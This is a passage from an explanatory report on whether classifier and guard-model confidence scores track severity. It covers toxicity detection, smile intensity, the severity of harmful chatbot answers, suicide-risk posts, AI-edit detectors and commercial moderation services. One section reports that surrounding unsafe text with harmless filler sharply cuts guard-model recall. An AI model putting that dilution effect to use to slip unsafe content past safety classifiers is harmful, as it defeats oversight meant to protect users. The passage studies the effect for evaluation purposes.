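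*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested three open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Performance was measured with macro-F1, which gives harmful and harmless sentences equal weight and has a maximum of 100. When half the sentences were harmful, the models scored between 64 and 74 on the Implicit Hate Corpus, where about 87% of the hateful sentences were implicit. They scored between 83 and 90 on a collection of toxic Wikipedia comments, where 35% of the toxic sentences were implicit.

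That comparison has a confounder, because hate speech may be harder to recognise than general toxicity even when it is explicit. Ghorbanpour and Fraser therefore also compared explicit and implicit sentences within each dataset, and the models recognised the explicit ones more reliably.

All these results are about detection. They show that implicit hostility falls below a threshold more often, without showing how severe it is.

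### Combining the parts of a long text

A long text usually contains a mix of sentences, which the classifier has to combine into a single score. Suppose one sentence in a ten-sentence post is a grave threat with a logit of 6, and the other nine are neutral, with logits of −3. If the classifier averages the logits, it gets (6 − 27)/10 = −2.1, which is a score of 0.11. The score is 0.998 if it takes the highest logit instead.

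A two-word insult with a logit of 4 has no neutral sentences around it, so it scores 0.98 under either rule. This is far above the post containing the threat under averaging, and slightly below it under the maximum. Adding a single neutral sentence to the threat is enough to put it below the insult under averaging, because the mean logit of the threat and that sentence is 1.5, which gives a score of 0.82. Averaging probabilities instead of logits hardly helps, since the ten-sentence post then scores 0.14.

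Naive Bayes instead starts with the log-odds that any given text is toxic and adds a positive or negative amount for each word. Suppose the starting log-odds are −2, meaning about 12% of texts are toxic. The insult has a logit of 4, so it must contribute 6. If someone writes it twice, it contributes 12 and the logit rises to 10, even though the second copy adds no information. By the same calculation, the threat contributes 8 and each neutral sentence −1.

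| Text | Average logit | Highest logit | Added evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-word insult | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The same insult, written twice | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99995 |
| Post with one threat and nine neutral sentences | 0.11 | 0.998 | 0.05 |
| The same post, with the threat written twice | 0.20 | 0.998 | 0.993 |

A classifier that adds up evidence gives a higher score to text that repeats evidence for the class, which also matters when a model writes text to maximise that score. Length alone doesn't raise the score, because neutral sentences can count against the class.

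Taking the maximum has a different weakness, which is that each extra passage adds another chance of a false high score. If the classifier wrongly gives a high score to 1% of harmless passages, and its errors are independent, a harmless document with 50 passages has about a 39% chance of a high score. The method is still common for long texts. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), which measures toxicity in peer reviews, splits long comments into overlapping windows of 510 tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the highest toxicity probability among them.

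The dedicated classifiers in Yue's comparison used only the first 256 tokens of a text, so a threat after that point could not affect the score. Cutting a text short can also raise its score. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) warns that cutting a text mid-word may leave a fragment that looks like profanity and triggers the classifier.

The amount of text scored at once matters too. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) compared Perspective's scores for whole documents with averages over chunks of 2,000 and 5,000 characters. It concluded that labelling pieces of a document with the whole document's score would be inaccurate.

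### Measured effects of length

Modern language models combine sentences using attention rather than a fixed rule. Attention gives each token a share of a fixed total weight, so harmless text can draw weight away from a harmful passage. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured this effect in guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. They surrounded short unsafe texts with harmless Wikipedia passages, for a total length of about 250 to 32,000 words.

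Across 15 guard-model configurations, recall (the share of unsafe texts caught) fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. The share of safe texts correctly passed fell by only about 1 point. The drop in recall varied greatly by model. Llama Guard 3's recall fell from 66% to 15%, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell from 84% to 69%.

Longer inputs might be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to dilution, so Chen and colleagues also padded them with copies of the unsafe text. Recall fell from 76% to 25% with harmless filler, but only from 85% to 68% with copies. Most of the loss therefore came from the shrinking share of unsafe text. In six models they examined more closely, filler reduced the attention on the unsafe text by a factor of 3 to 5 and narrowed the gap between the logits for "unsafe" and "safe". With copies, the gap did not shrink systematically.

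Two other studies also found dilution. Ghorbanpour and Fraser asked their models to list the harmful sentences in collections of up to 200 sentences, and the models found a smaller share of the harmful ones as the number of harmless ones grew. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) found that placing harmless Wikipedia documents alongside users' queries pushed guard models towards the answer "safe".

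Text shown without its surroundings can score too high. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser presented each sentence separately, LLaMA-3 labeled 71% of the Implicit Hate Corpus as hateful, while the true share was 38%. It came much closer to the true share when it picked sentences from a list. The two tasks used different instructions, so length may not be the only reason, but a study of suicide-risk scores in the next section also found that single-sentence statements were over-rated.

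For ordinary toxicity classifiers, the evidence is more mixed. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) used 20 prompts that asked ChatGPT for insults, either with no set length or with a target of 100 words. The insults averaged 20 words without a target and 74 words with one, and their average Perspective scores were 0.478 and 0.463. Repeating the shorter responses 25 times raised their scores slightly. Length may have made so little difference because the longer insults had room for more abuse as well as more neutral words.

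Studies that compare existing texts point in different directions:

- *TrustGPT* (2023) found that toxicity in generated text peaked at a length of around 10 and then declined.
- *Mitigating Toxic Degeneration with Empathetic Data* (2022) also found lower average scores for longer outputs, but attributed this to prompts that were meant to provoke toxic text.
- *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations* (2025) found that, in most of the countries it covered, posts that Perspective marked as toxic were longer than other posts.
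- *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes a fairly long text that got an extremely high score, apparently because of a few words that weren't offensive in context.

These comparisons can't separate the effect of length on a classifier's score from differences in what people or models tend to write at each length. For example, an angry rant may be both longer and more toxic than a polite reply. The controlled tests are more informative and suggest that short text scores higher mainly because it contains little harmless material.

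Short texts may also get less reliable scores. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* found that automatic scores tended to agree better with human ratings when the generated passages were longer. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) excluded comments of fewer than 15 or more than 300 characters because toxicity models have known problems at both extremes.

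There is less evidence about the effect of length on sentiment scores than on toxicity scores. Averaging also applies to a long film review with one furious paragraph, but how much a sentiment classifier dilutes that paragraph depends on its design. Measuring the dilution would require a test like the one with harmless filler.

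## Experiments that compare confidence with measured intensity

Padding a text with harmless filler shows what moves a classifier's score, but testing whether the score follows intensity requires measuring the intensity of the same material without the classifier. In experiments that did this for smiles, harmful chatbot answers and posts about suicide, yes/no classifiers captured some information about intensity but measured it less well than the best models that had learned from graded examples or received a definition of each level. For human writing edited by AI, a yes/no detector did as well as the best model trained on degrees of editing.

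### Smiles

People who study facial expressions often want to know how strong a smile is, as well as whether there is one. Grading smiles takes more time and money than marking each image "smile" or "no smile", so some researchers trained a classifier on the cheaper labels and used its output as a measure of the smile's strength.

The classifier was a support vector machine. In its simplest form, it adds up weighted features, as logistic regression does, but it chooses the weights to leave the widest possible gap between the two classes. The sum, z, is called the decision value, and it is positive for a smile. During training, the penalty for an image labelled "smile" is

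loss = max(0, 1 − z)

The penalty is 0.6 when z is 0.4, and zero whenever z is 1 or more. If a faint smile gets a decision value of 3 and a broad grin gets 1.2, neither is penalized, so training does nothing to correct their order.

*Estimating smile intensity* (Girard, Cohn and De la Torre, 2015) compared these decision values with the output of models trained on smiles graded by intensity. Some of these models chose among several intensity levels and others predicted a number, but both kinds estimated intensity better than the decision values did. *Automatic Detection and Intensity Estimation of Spontaneous Smiles* (Girard, 2014) had already reported the same result for two large databases of spontaneous expressions, two kinds of image features and two ways of compressing them. Because the result held across databases and features, it is unlikely to come from one badly chosen set of features.

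Girard and colleagues found that intensity labels give better estimates than decision values. They conclude that researchers have to collect intensity labels, which is a slightly stronger claim than their comparison supports, because a decision value can be less accurate and still tend to rise as smiles get broader.

The models that chose among levels were also better at the original yes/no task of detecting a smile. This may be because graded labels mark which smiles are faint, and so indicate where the boundary between a smile and a neutral face lies.

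Some later work still uses the shortcut, but for a less demanding purpose. In *Dynamics of facial actions for assessing smile genuineness*, Kawulok, Nalepa and colleagues (2021) wanted to tell spontaneous smiles from posed ones by how they develop over time. For each video frame, they estimated the intensity of 17 facial movements, such as raising the cheeks or pulling up the corners of the lips. A support vector machine then combined these intensities into one value between −1 and 1, with 0 as the boundary between "non-smile" and "smile". They treated this value as the intensity of the smile and used its slope over short stretches of video to find where the smile began, peaked and faded.

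This only requires the value to rise and fall with one person's smile. The video shows the same face throughout, and the camera and lighting probably change little, so the condition of equal ambiguity is much more plausible than it would be for photographs of strangers. The classifier's inputs are also already measurements of intensity, an advantage that text classifiers usually lack.

The method distinguished spontaneous smiles from posed ones about as well as methods that track points on the face or analyse its texture. This suggests that the values are useful for timing a smile, but the comparison didn't test whether they measure its intensity. A smile scored 0.9 in one person's video may not be broader than one scored 0.6 in another's.

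### Harmful answers from chatbots

Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for guard models in *BingoGuard*. Their test set contains 988 answers to harmful requests on 11 topics, and experts checked and labelled the severity of each answer from 1 to 4. For invasions of privacy, level 1 is a general discussion, level 2 is general instructions, level 3 is detailed instructions, and level 4 is instructions that someone could act on. The harm also shifts from individuals to groups between levels 3 and 4.

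The scale combines seven considerations, including how graphic the answer is and whether it warns against the harm or supports it. People found the scale hard to apply consistently. Six annotators graded a sample of 200 answers, with at least three annotators per answer. Their agreement was 0.67 on ordinal Krippendorff's alpha, a measure for ordered levels on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even a perfect measure of severity would therefore disagree with some of the labels.

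A guard model's verdict begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe", so its confidence score is the probability it gives to "unsafe". Yin and colleagues averaged this probability over answers at each severity level for three guard models: Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge, and their own BingoGuard, which was also trained on severity levels. The averages for Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge did not rise steadily with severity. BingoGuard's came closer to doing so, but the averages for BingoGuard and Llama Guard 3 were above 0.9 at every level, so each model's scores for mild and extreme answers differed by less than 0.1 on average.

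The share of answers that each model flagged as unsafe looks quite different:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| MD-Judge | 17.2% | 62.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| BingoGuard | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% |

Detection rises steeply from level 1 to level 3 and then levels off or falls slightly. The reported averages probably cover only the answers that the model flagged. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 10.2% of the level 1 answers. If it flags an answer when "unsafe" is more likely than "safe", every answer it passed had a probability of "unsafe" below 0.5. Its average over all level 1 answers could then be at most 0.102 × 1 + 0.898 × 0.5, or about 0.55. The reported average is above 0.9, so it must leave out most of the answers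 that the model passed.

On that reading, the two results are consistent because severity strongly affects whether a guard model flags an answer, at least up to level 3, but has little effect on the model's confidence once it has flagged one.

Detection rates at level 1 are also low partly because safety policies differ on where harm begins. Yin and colleagues note that other policies may count their level 1 answers as safe. They left these answers out of BingoGuard's yes/no training because including them made the model worse on other tests. A steep rise in detection from level 1 to level 2 may therefore reflect each model's threshold for harm more than how finely it measures severity.

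A stricter test compares answers to the same request, which keeps the subject constant. The test set had more than one answer for 279 requests. The order of the models' probabilities did not match the order of severity for 56 of these requests (20%) with Llama Guard 3, 70 (25%) with MD-Judge and 80 (29%) with BingoGuard. Random scores would put two answers in the wrong order half the time, and three or more answers even more often, so the probabilities do contain information about severity.

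BingoGuard had the most mismatches, even though it was the only one of the three models trained on severity. Its averages can be better ordered despite these mismatches because averaging over many answers hides individual errors. Average scores were above 0.9 at every level, so tiny differences in probability may also decide the order of two answers.

BingoGuard does much better when it predicts a severity level directly. Its macro-F1 was 78.4 out of 100, compared with 44.2 for GPT-4o without examples and 54.3 with five examples. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and macro-F1 gives every level equal weight. BingoGuard was trained on answers from the same source as the test set, so the gap probably exaggerates its skill on unfamiliar material. Still, the result shows that a network can learn a lot about severity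 that its probability of "unsafe" doesn't reflect.

Learning to grade severity also made little difference to detection. BingoGuard detected 79.2% of the harmful answers with severity training and 78.9% without it. But training on the yes/no task improved grading, where the model scored 78.4 with both kinds of training and 69.3 with severity training alone. In the smile experiments, graded labels did improve detection, so that benefit may depend on the material or on how a model learns from the grades.

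Yin and colleagues suggest that the confidence scores don't track severity because the models only learned to reproduce "safe" and "unsafe" labels. This fits with cross-entropy loss, which doesn't account for degree. They also suggest that MD-Judge was less overconfident because its developers trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Its scores still didn't track severity, which shows that a score can be unsaturated and still not measure degree.

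### Posts about suicide

Confusing confidence with severity could be especially harmful when someone writes about suicide. A person who feels hopeless needs a different response from a person who has a plan and the means to carry it out, but a classifier could label both people's messages as self-harm with equal confidence.

Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. A psychiatrist, who is one of the three authors, graded each post on four levels based on an established clinical scale:

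- **Indicator:** the post mentions suicide but shows no clear risk to the writer, for example because the writer is worried about a friend.
- **Ideation:** the writer expresses hopelessness or a wish not to exist, without a specific plan.
- **Behavior:** the writer is considering a method, has access to the means or shows other signs of intent.
- **Attempt:** the post describes a past or imminent attempt, or another immediate danger.

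OpenAI's moderation service returns separate scores for self-harm content, intent to self-harm and instructions for self-harm. Krishnan and colleagues converted these scores into the four levels in two ways. The first applied cut-offs of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70 to the higher of the content and intent scores. The second applied its own cut-offs to a weighted average of all three scores. They compared the results with those of general-purpose language models that received the psychiatrist's description of each level and had to choose one level.

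They also trained four small models on the graded posts. The best started from MentalBERT, a language model trained on mental-health forums. The table shows macro-F1 and quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) for the four levels. QWK measures agreement on ordered levels and counts an error of two levels four times as heavily as an error of one. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The first column shows F1 for the simpler task of separating the upper two levels from the lower two.

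| Method | F1, high or low risk | Macro-F1, four levels | QWK, four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation, higher score | 0.850 | 0.377 | 0.567 |
| OpenAI moderation, weighted average | 0.860 | 0.395 | 0.604 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with clinical definitions | 0.836 | 0.562 | 0.696 |
| MentalBERT trained on the posts | 0.818 | 0.487 | 0.607 |

The moderation service was slightly better than Claude Haiku 4.5 at separating high from low risk, but clearly worse at choosing among four levels. Its score of 0.860 for separating high from low risk is only 0.07 above the 0.79 that a program would have scored by calling every post high-risk, since about 65% of the posts were.

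Typical content and intent scores rose with each level, but the ranges overlapped heavily, especially between Ideation and Behavior. The weighted average put 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts in the Attempt category. In a real service, errors like these could send emergency help to people who need a conversation, and staff who see too many false alarms may start to overlook real emergencies.

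Some of the errors may come from the cut-offs. Krishnan and colleagues set them by eye after looking at the distribution of scores for these posts, and they acknowledge that a systematic method might do better. Macro-F1 and QWK both depend on the cut-offs as well as the scores, so neither measures how well the scores alone order the posts. Better cut-offs could make the levels more accurate, but they couldn't separate an Ideation post from a Behavior post with the same score.

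The comparison also favours the prompted language models, because one psychiatrist wrote both the definitions and the models' instructions and graded all the posts. A model that followed his instructions was likely to agree with him. He wrote the definitions and instructions before grading any posts, which removes one possible source of bias, but the instructions and grades still reflect the same person's judgement. Two other psychiatrists graded a sample of 20 posts with the same definitions and never differed from him by more than one level. This agreement is encouraging, but 20 posts are too few to show how well they would agree on the difficult cases.

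The language models also differed from the moderation service in two ways: they received a definition of severity, and they were different systems built for different purposes. The service looks for content that breaks a policy, while the psychiatrist judged how urgently the writer needed help. Krishnan and colleagues therefore say that the experiment can't show that the clinical definitions caused the improvement. The margin on QWK is also somewhat uncertain, because the 95% intervals for the service and Claude Haiku 4.5 overlap slightly, though their intervals on macro-F1 don't.

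Graded labels alone were not enough for a good result. The four small models trained on the posts had QWKs between 0.53 and 0.61, no better than the moderation service. They had only 54 Ideation posts to learn from, and none of the models used the order of the levels. Graded examples were more helpful to a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding 32 of them to its instructions raised its QWK from 0.698 to 0.769 on the 452 posts set aside for that test.

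Krishnan and colleagues then repeated the comparison on 405 single sentences written by a clinician, which ranged from "My shoes are tied" to statements about an attempt in progress. The prompted language models reached a QWK between 0.80 and 0.90. The moderation service's QWK fell to about 0.40, and its F1 for separating high from low risk fell to between 0.40 and 0.43.

They attribute the fall to the service rating lower-risk statements too high. That can't be the whole explanation, because only 135 of the 405 statements were high-risk, and even calling every statement high-risk would have given an F1 of 0.50. The version with the higher F1, 0.43, chose the correct level for 50.6% of the statements. It can have recognised at most 75 of the 135 high-risk statements, since with any more, an F1 of 0.43 would require more false alarms than that accuracy allows. It must therefore also have rated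 at least 60 high-risk statements too low.

The cut-offs may again be partly responsible, since they came from Reddit posts, which are usually much longer than single sentences. If sentences get scores in a different range, cut-offs that work for posts will put many sentences in the wrong level, even if the scores rank them fairly well. A platform that set its cut-offs on one kind of text and applied them to another would run the same risk.

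### Human writing edited by AI

Detectors of AI-written text provide the best evidence that a yes/no classifier can measure degree. Developers usually train them on texts written entirely by people or entirely by AI, but many real texts fall in between, because people ask a language model to correct or rewrite their drafts. If a detector measures degree, its score should rise with the amount of AI editing.

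In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) built detectors for scientific writing. They took passages from papers written before ChatGPT's release and had 15 language models write replacements. One detector, SnapJudge, reads an image of the passage, and another reads its text. Both learned only from the labels "human" and "AI". The researchers tested them on three general collections of AI-edited writing and a set of edited passages from scientific papers.

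Huang and colleagues measured the degree of editing with a language model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They calculated the distance between the original and the edited version, counted any distance below 0.03 as 0 and any distance above 0.15 as 1, and scaled the values in between. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each detector's scores and this measure, averaged over the collections.

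| Detector | What it learned from | Correlation with degree of editing |
|---|---|---|
| EditLens, Llama version | Degree of editing | 0.651 |
| SnapJudge | "Human" or "AI" | 0.649 |
| Text detector from the same study | "Human" or "AI" | 0.624 |
| EditLens, RoBERTa version | Degree of editing | 0.561 |
| Binoculars | No labels | 0.420 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | No labels | 0.345 |

SnapJudge did about as well as the better version of EditLens, a detector trained to predict the degree of editing, and outperformed the other version. The measure should have favoured EditLens, because it follows the procedure EditLens's developers used. However, one of the collections came from scientific papers, which are SnapJudge's speciality, and EditLens performs poorly on mathematical proofs.

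The share of texts that SnapJudge flags also rises with the amount of AI editing. The APT-Eval collection contains human writing that AI polished to different degrees. At a very strict threshold, SnapJudge flagged 2.9% of the texts with extremely minor polishing, 3.2% with minor polishing, 14.2% with slightly major polishing and 40.8% with major polishing. If the detector had learned only to recognise text written entirely by AI, these figures would all be close to zero.

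However, the correlation is not very informative about the top of the scale. Every distance above 0.15 counts as 1, so a heavily edited text and a completely rewritten one get the same value, and putting them in the wrong order doesn't lower a detector's correlation.

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that SnapJudge has trouble here. They tested it on reviews of scientific papers, some written by people and polished by AI, and others written by AI. If the scores closely followed the degree of AI involvement, a high enough threshold would separate the two groups. When they set the threshold to flag at most 1% of the polished reviews, SnapJudge caught 56.6% of the AI-written reviews in an easier set and only 12.0% in a harder one. Many polished reviews therefore scored as high as AI-written ones.

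The researchers largely solved this problem by adding a third label, "AI-polished", and training a new version of SnapJudge with otherwise the same model and training method. The new version classified as AI-generated 98.0% of the AI-written reviews in the easier set, 96.5% of those in the harder set, and fewer than 1% of the polished reviews. Because the two versions differ in little else, this is one of the clearest demonstrations that labels which distinguish degrees can help. The results also show that a correlation of 0.649 can hide serious errors in the part of the scale that matters for a particular decision.

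*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that yes/no training can capture degree. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers used these numbers to train linear probes, which are simple classifiers (here, logistic regressions), to tell human-written from AI-written text. One version trains a separate probe for each layer and averages their scores, and the other trains a single probe on all the layers together.

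Quaremba and colleagues tested both versions of the probe on 800 texts from APT-Eval, 200 from each level of polishing. They measured the degree of editing by the change in meaning, the number of characters changed and the number of words the original and edited texts had in common. The scores of the layer-by-layer version correlated strongly with all three measures, and those of the combined version correlated moderately. Results on the texts used to develop EditLens were similar. They did not compare the probes with models trained on the degree of editing, so it is not clear how much accuracy the probes lose by being trained on yes/no labels.

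The two versions were almost equally good at telling human from AI-written text of the kinds they had trained on. The largest gap across 16 tests was about 0.02 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Someone comparing only these scores could not have known that one version followed the degree of editing much better than the other.

The probes' scores also don't saturate, because they are weighted sums that don't pass through a sigmoid. Huang and colleagues similarly used logits in the three-class version of SnapJudge, because the probabilities at very strict thresholds were too close together for the computer to distinguish.

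### Why AI editing may be an easier case

None of these studies tested why yes/no scores follow some kinds of intensity better than others, so the explanation below is an inference from their results.

AI editing may be easier to measure because more editing usually produces more of the same evidence. *MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that separately estimates what share of a text's words AI has edited and how large the average edit is. Multiplying the two gives the total amount of editing. For example, editing 80% of the words with an average edit size of 0.2 gives 0.16, the same total as editing 20% with an average size of 0.8.

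When Bao and colleagues applied the detector to APT-Eval, the estimated total rose from 0.085 for the lightest polishing to 0.317 for the heaviest. Most of the increase came from the number of edited words, while the average size of an edit stayed fairly stable. This suggests that heavier polishing mostly meant edits in more places, although the detector estimates the size of edits less accurately than their number and may have missed some of the change in size.

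A classifier that adds up evidence would give higher scores to texts with more edited sentences. Suppose a text starts with a logit of −3 and each edited sentence adds 0.5. The score is 0.12 with two edited sentences, 0.50 with six, and 0.88 with ten. The score rises with degree because both depend on the number of edited sentences, even though the classifier has learned nothing about degree.

The severity of a harmful answer often depends on details that barely change a classifier's confidence that the answer is harmful. A single detail can make general instructions usable, but the answer may already have been obviously harmful. If the detail raises the logit from 4 to 4.2, the score rises only from 0.982 to 0.985. Similarly, a short phrase about having access to the means can move a post about suicide from Ideation to Behavior, while the rest of the post provides most of the evidence that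 it concerns self-harm.

This explanation fits smiles less well. A broader smile presumably also provides more evidence of a smile, but models trained on graded smiles still did better. This could be because some people's mouths turn up at rest and other people's smiles barely show, so the same decision value could correspond to different intensities in different people. That would explain why the shortcut is more promising for tracking one person's smile over time than for comparing people.

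The range of the material may also affect the correlations. The collections of AI-edited text run from barely changed to heavily rewritten, which makes a high correlation easier to get. It is harder to get when every text clearly belongs to the class or comes close to it. All the posts about suicide came from a forum for people in crisis, and the averages for guard models probably covered only answers that the models had already flagged. AI detectors may therefore be no better at measuring degree than the other classifiers, which would be consistent with SnapJudge's difficulty with polished and AI-written reviews.

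An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the number of edited words constant and varying only how much each edit changes the text. If detector scores track the degree of editing because evidence accumulates across edited words, the correlation should fall sharply. If they track it because the collections cover a wide range of editing, the correlation should stay high as long as the edits range from trivial to drastic.

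## Severity and confidence in content moderation

Online platforms use classifiers to decide whether to remove a post, limit who sees it, send it to a human reviewer or alert someone to an emergency. These decisions depend on both how likely the post is to break a rule and how much harm it would do, but many moderation services measure only one.

### What the services return

The large commercial services define their numbers in public documentation, such as Google Cloud's *ClassificationCategory*, AWS's *Score definitions*, Microsoft's *Harm categories* and OpenAI's *Moderation*.

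| Service | Confidence or probability | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Four levels, the only basis for blocking | Not used |
| Google Cloud's filters for Gemini | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Google Cloud's text moderation | One number per category | Only in version 2, for some categories |
| Amazon Bedrock | Only for personal information | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, for harmful content and prompt attacks |
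| Azure AI Content Safety | None | 0 to 7 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0 to 1 per category | None |
| Perspective | 0 to 1 per attribute | None, though one attribute is "Severe Toxicity" |

Even Google's own filters for Gemini differ in whether they use severity. The Gemini API's adjustable filters, from the earlier example of the robot sentences, don't use severity scores. They are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. On Google's cloud platform, developers who configure the filters through the API can use both probability and severity scores, but those who use the web console can use only probability.

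When the cloud filters use both scores, they block a response if either one reaches the chosen level, so adding severity to the rule can block more text but never less. In a sample output from Google Cloud, a blocked response has a high probability score for dangerous content (0.95) and a medium severity score (0.43). Even the most lenient blocking setting, which acts only on high scores, would block this response because of its probability. A developer who wants to allow content that is certainly harmful but mild has to turn off automatic blocking and write a rule for the returned scores, an option that Google Cloud doesn't offer to everyone.

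OpenAI's moderation scores are the model's confidence that a text or image contains something in a category. Some categories have a more serious subcategory, such as graphic violence within violence, which gives a rough idea of severity, but subcategory scores are also confidence scores. For a frame from a war film, OpenAI's guide shows 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. The 0.38 indicates low confidence that the image is graphic, not a mild level of gore.

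The model also scores worse on the subcategories than on the broader categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. It is 0.83 for harassment but 0.64 for threatening harassment, and 0.84 for self-harm but 0.67 for instructions for self-harm. Rarity may explain some of the gap, because this measure tends to be lower for rare categories.

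OpenAI's confidence scores may not be calibrated probabilities. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes an older version of the documentation that warned developers not to interpret the scores as probabilities. The current guide doesn't repeat the warning, but it says rules based on the scores may need recalibration when OpenAI updates the model.

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, weeks before its planned closure, though Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February. Its "Severe Toxicity" score is a probability too. Perspective learned from the share of raters who called a comment toxic, so a comment that 6 out of 10 raters called toxic got a label of 0.6, according to ModsysML's *Google*, a copy of Perspective's developer notes. Asking about severe toxicity raises the cut-off, which helped in the earlier example of the insult and the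 polite call to remove rights. Ambiguity still affects the score, however.

Some products report both quantities in the same field. Hive, a moderation company, grades several kinds of text from 0 to 3, with 3 as the most severe. Its models for spam and child exploitation give only a yes-or-no result, so a 3 means only that the content is present, according to Hive's *Text Moderation*. Sorting messages by level would therefore put ordinary spam next to the worst threats.

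A software library documented by Mozilla.ai gives developers a single interface to several moderation services. According to *Azure Content Safety*, the library divides Azure's severity level by 7 to get a score. According to *OpenAI Moderation*, it uses OpenAI's category probability as the score. Both pages describe a higher score as "riskier". Suppose a developer sets a rule to hide everything scoring above 0.5. With Azure, the rule hides content at severity level 4 or higher. With OpenAI, it hides any content with a category probability above 0.5, however mild the content is. Switching services could therefore change the moderation policy considerably, even if the rule stays the same.

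### Close match or serious harm?

AWS states that Bedrock's severity score measures how well a text fits the criteria of a given safety check, not how certain the model is. A score of 0 means the content is benign, and a score of 1 means it is the closest match to the definition.

However, how closely a text matches a definition is different from how much harm it does. "You are an idiot" matches the definition of an insult about as closely as any sentence could. A long, well-aimed humiliation might do far more damage, but it can hardly match the definition better. AWS's wording describes something like Zadeh's grade of membership, which can reach its maximum even when a text could be much more harmful.

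The score may still rise with severity in practice, for example if AWS trained the model on texts that people had graded by how harmful they were. AWS describes only the two ends of the scale, so customers would have to test this themselves. They could take texts that all clearly contain violence, from a threat to slap someone to a threat to blow up a building, and check whether the score rises with the severity of the threat. If every text got 1.0, the score would measure closeness to the category rather than severity.

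Microsoft's definition is closer to severity of harm. Azure's levels indicate how severe the consequences of showing the content would be. Microsoft describes each level and gives an example, so a platform can decide whether it agrees. For violence, "Some people just need to be slapped" is at level 3, advice on killing a stranger without getting caught is at level 5, and a plan to bomb a hospital is at level 7. The severity levels were a deliberate change from an older Microsoft product, Content Moderator, which Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* describes as using yes/no classification.

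The lower levels are less convincing as a measure of harm. In the hate category, "I hate cats" is at level 0, while a statement that police should not kill or mistreat Black people is at level 1. The second statement isn't more harmful, and it seems to get the higher level because it concerns a sensitive subject. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing Azure's shorter scale, which merges levels 0 and 1.

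Microsoft also has a four-level version of the scale. Its documentation, *Content filter severity levels*, could mislead someone setting a threshold because it calls the "low" threshold the least restrictive. That threshold blocks the most, since it flags everything of low severity and above.

### Which number each decision needs

A simple calculation shows how probability and severity affect different decisions. Let p be the probability that a post breaks a rule, and s the harm that it does if it breaks the rule and stays up. Suppose that wrongly removing a harmless post costs 4 units of harm, and that having a person review a post costs 0.5. Suppose also that reviewers always decide correctly and that nobody sees the post while it waits. The expected costs are then

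- p × s for leaving the post up,
- 4 × (1 − p) for removing it automatically,
- 0.5 for sending it to a reviewer.

The cheapest choice depends on p and s as follows:

| Severity (s) | Leave up | Send to a reviewer | Remove automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p below 0.50 | p from 0.50 to 0.875 | p above 0.875 |
| 10 | p below 0.05 | p from 0.05 to 0.875 | p above 0.875 |

Severity strongly affects which posts the platform should review, but it doesn't affect which posts the platform should remove without review. Automatic removal only saves the cost of a review, and whether that is worth the risk of a mistake depends on p.

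The confidence threshold for automatic removal is lower if people can see the post while it waits for review. If a tenth of the harm happens before a reviewer reaches it, the threshold falls to about 0.85 for a post with a severity of 1 and to 0.70 for a post with a severity of 10. A platform with slow reviewers therefore has a reason to remove severe posts at lower confidence.

A workflow that uses severity alone can remove too much content. In a brochure for Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft suggests blocking high-risk content automatically, sending medium-risk content to moderators and approving low-risk content. If the classifier were wrong about half the posts it placed at the highest level, half of the automatic blocks would be mistakes, and no one could tell this from the severity level alone.

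Platforms can also limit a post, for example by putting it behind a warning or recommending it to fewer people. The calculation above leaves out any harm from removing a real violation, but a platform may think deletion is too harsh for a crude joke. It then needs a severity score to choose between limiting and removing, even if the classifier's confidence that the joke breaks a rule is 100%.

Alerts need a low probability threshold, because missing someone in danger is much worse than checking on someone who is safe. They also need a severity score that measures danger to the person. In the study of posts about suicide, OpenAI's confidence scores often failed to distinguish hopelessness from a suicide plan. Azure's severity scale would be a poor substitute because it measures how content affects readers. Microsoft rates a grieving person's request for help with thoughts of self-harm level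 3, and a joke about an identity group killing themselves level 4. That order makes sense for deciding what to hide, but an emergency team should see the request for help first.

### Sorting a review queue

Most platforms have more posts than their reviewers can check, so the order of the queue determines which posts reviewers reach in time. Suppose two comments are waiting. Comment A is almost certainly a mild insult, with a 0.98 probability of breaking the rules and a severity of 1. Comment B may be a threat, with a probability of 0.40 and a severity of 10 if it is one.

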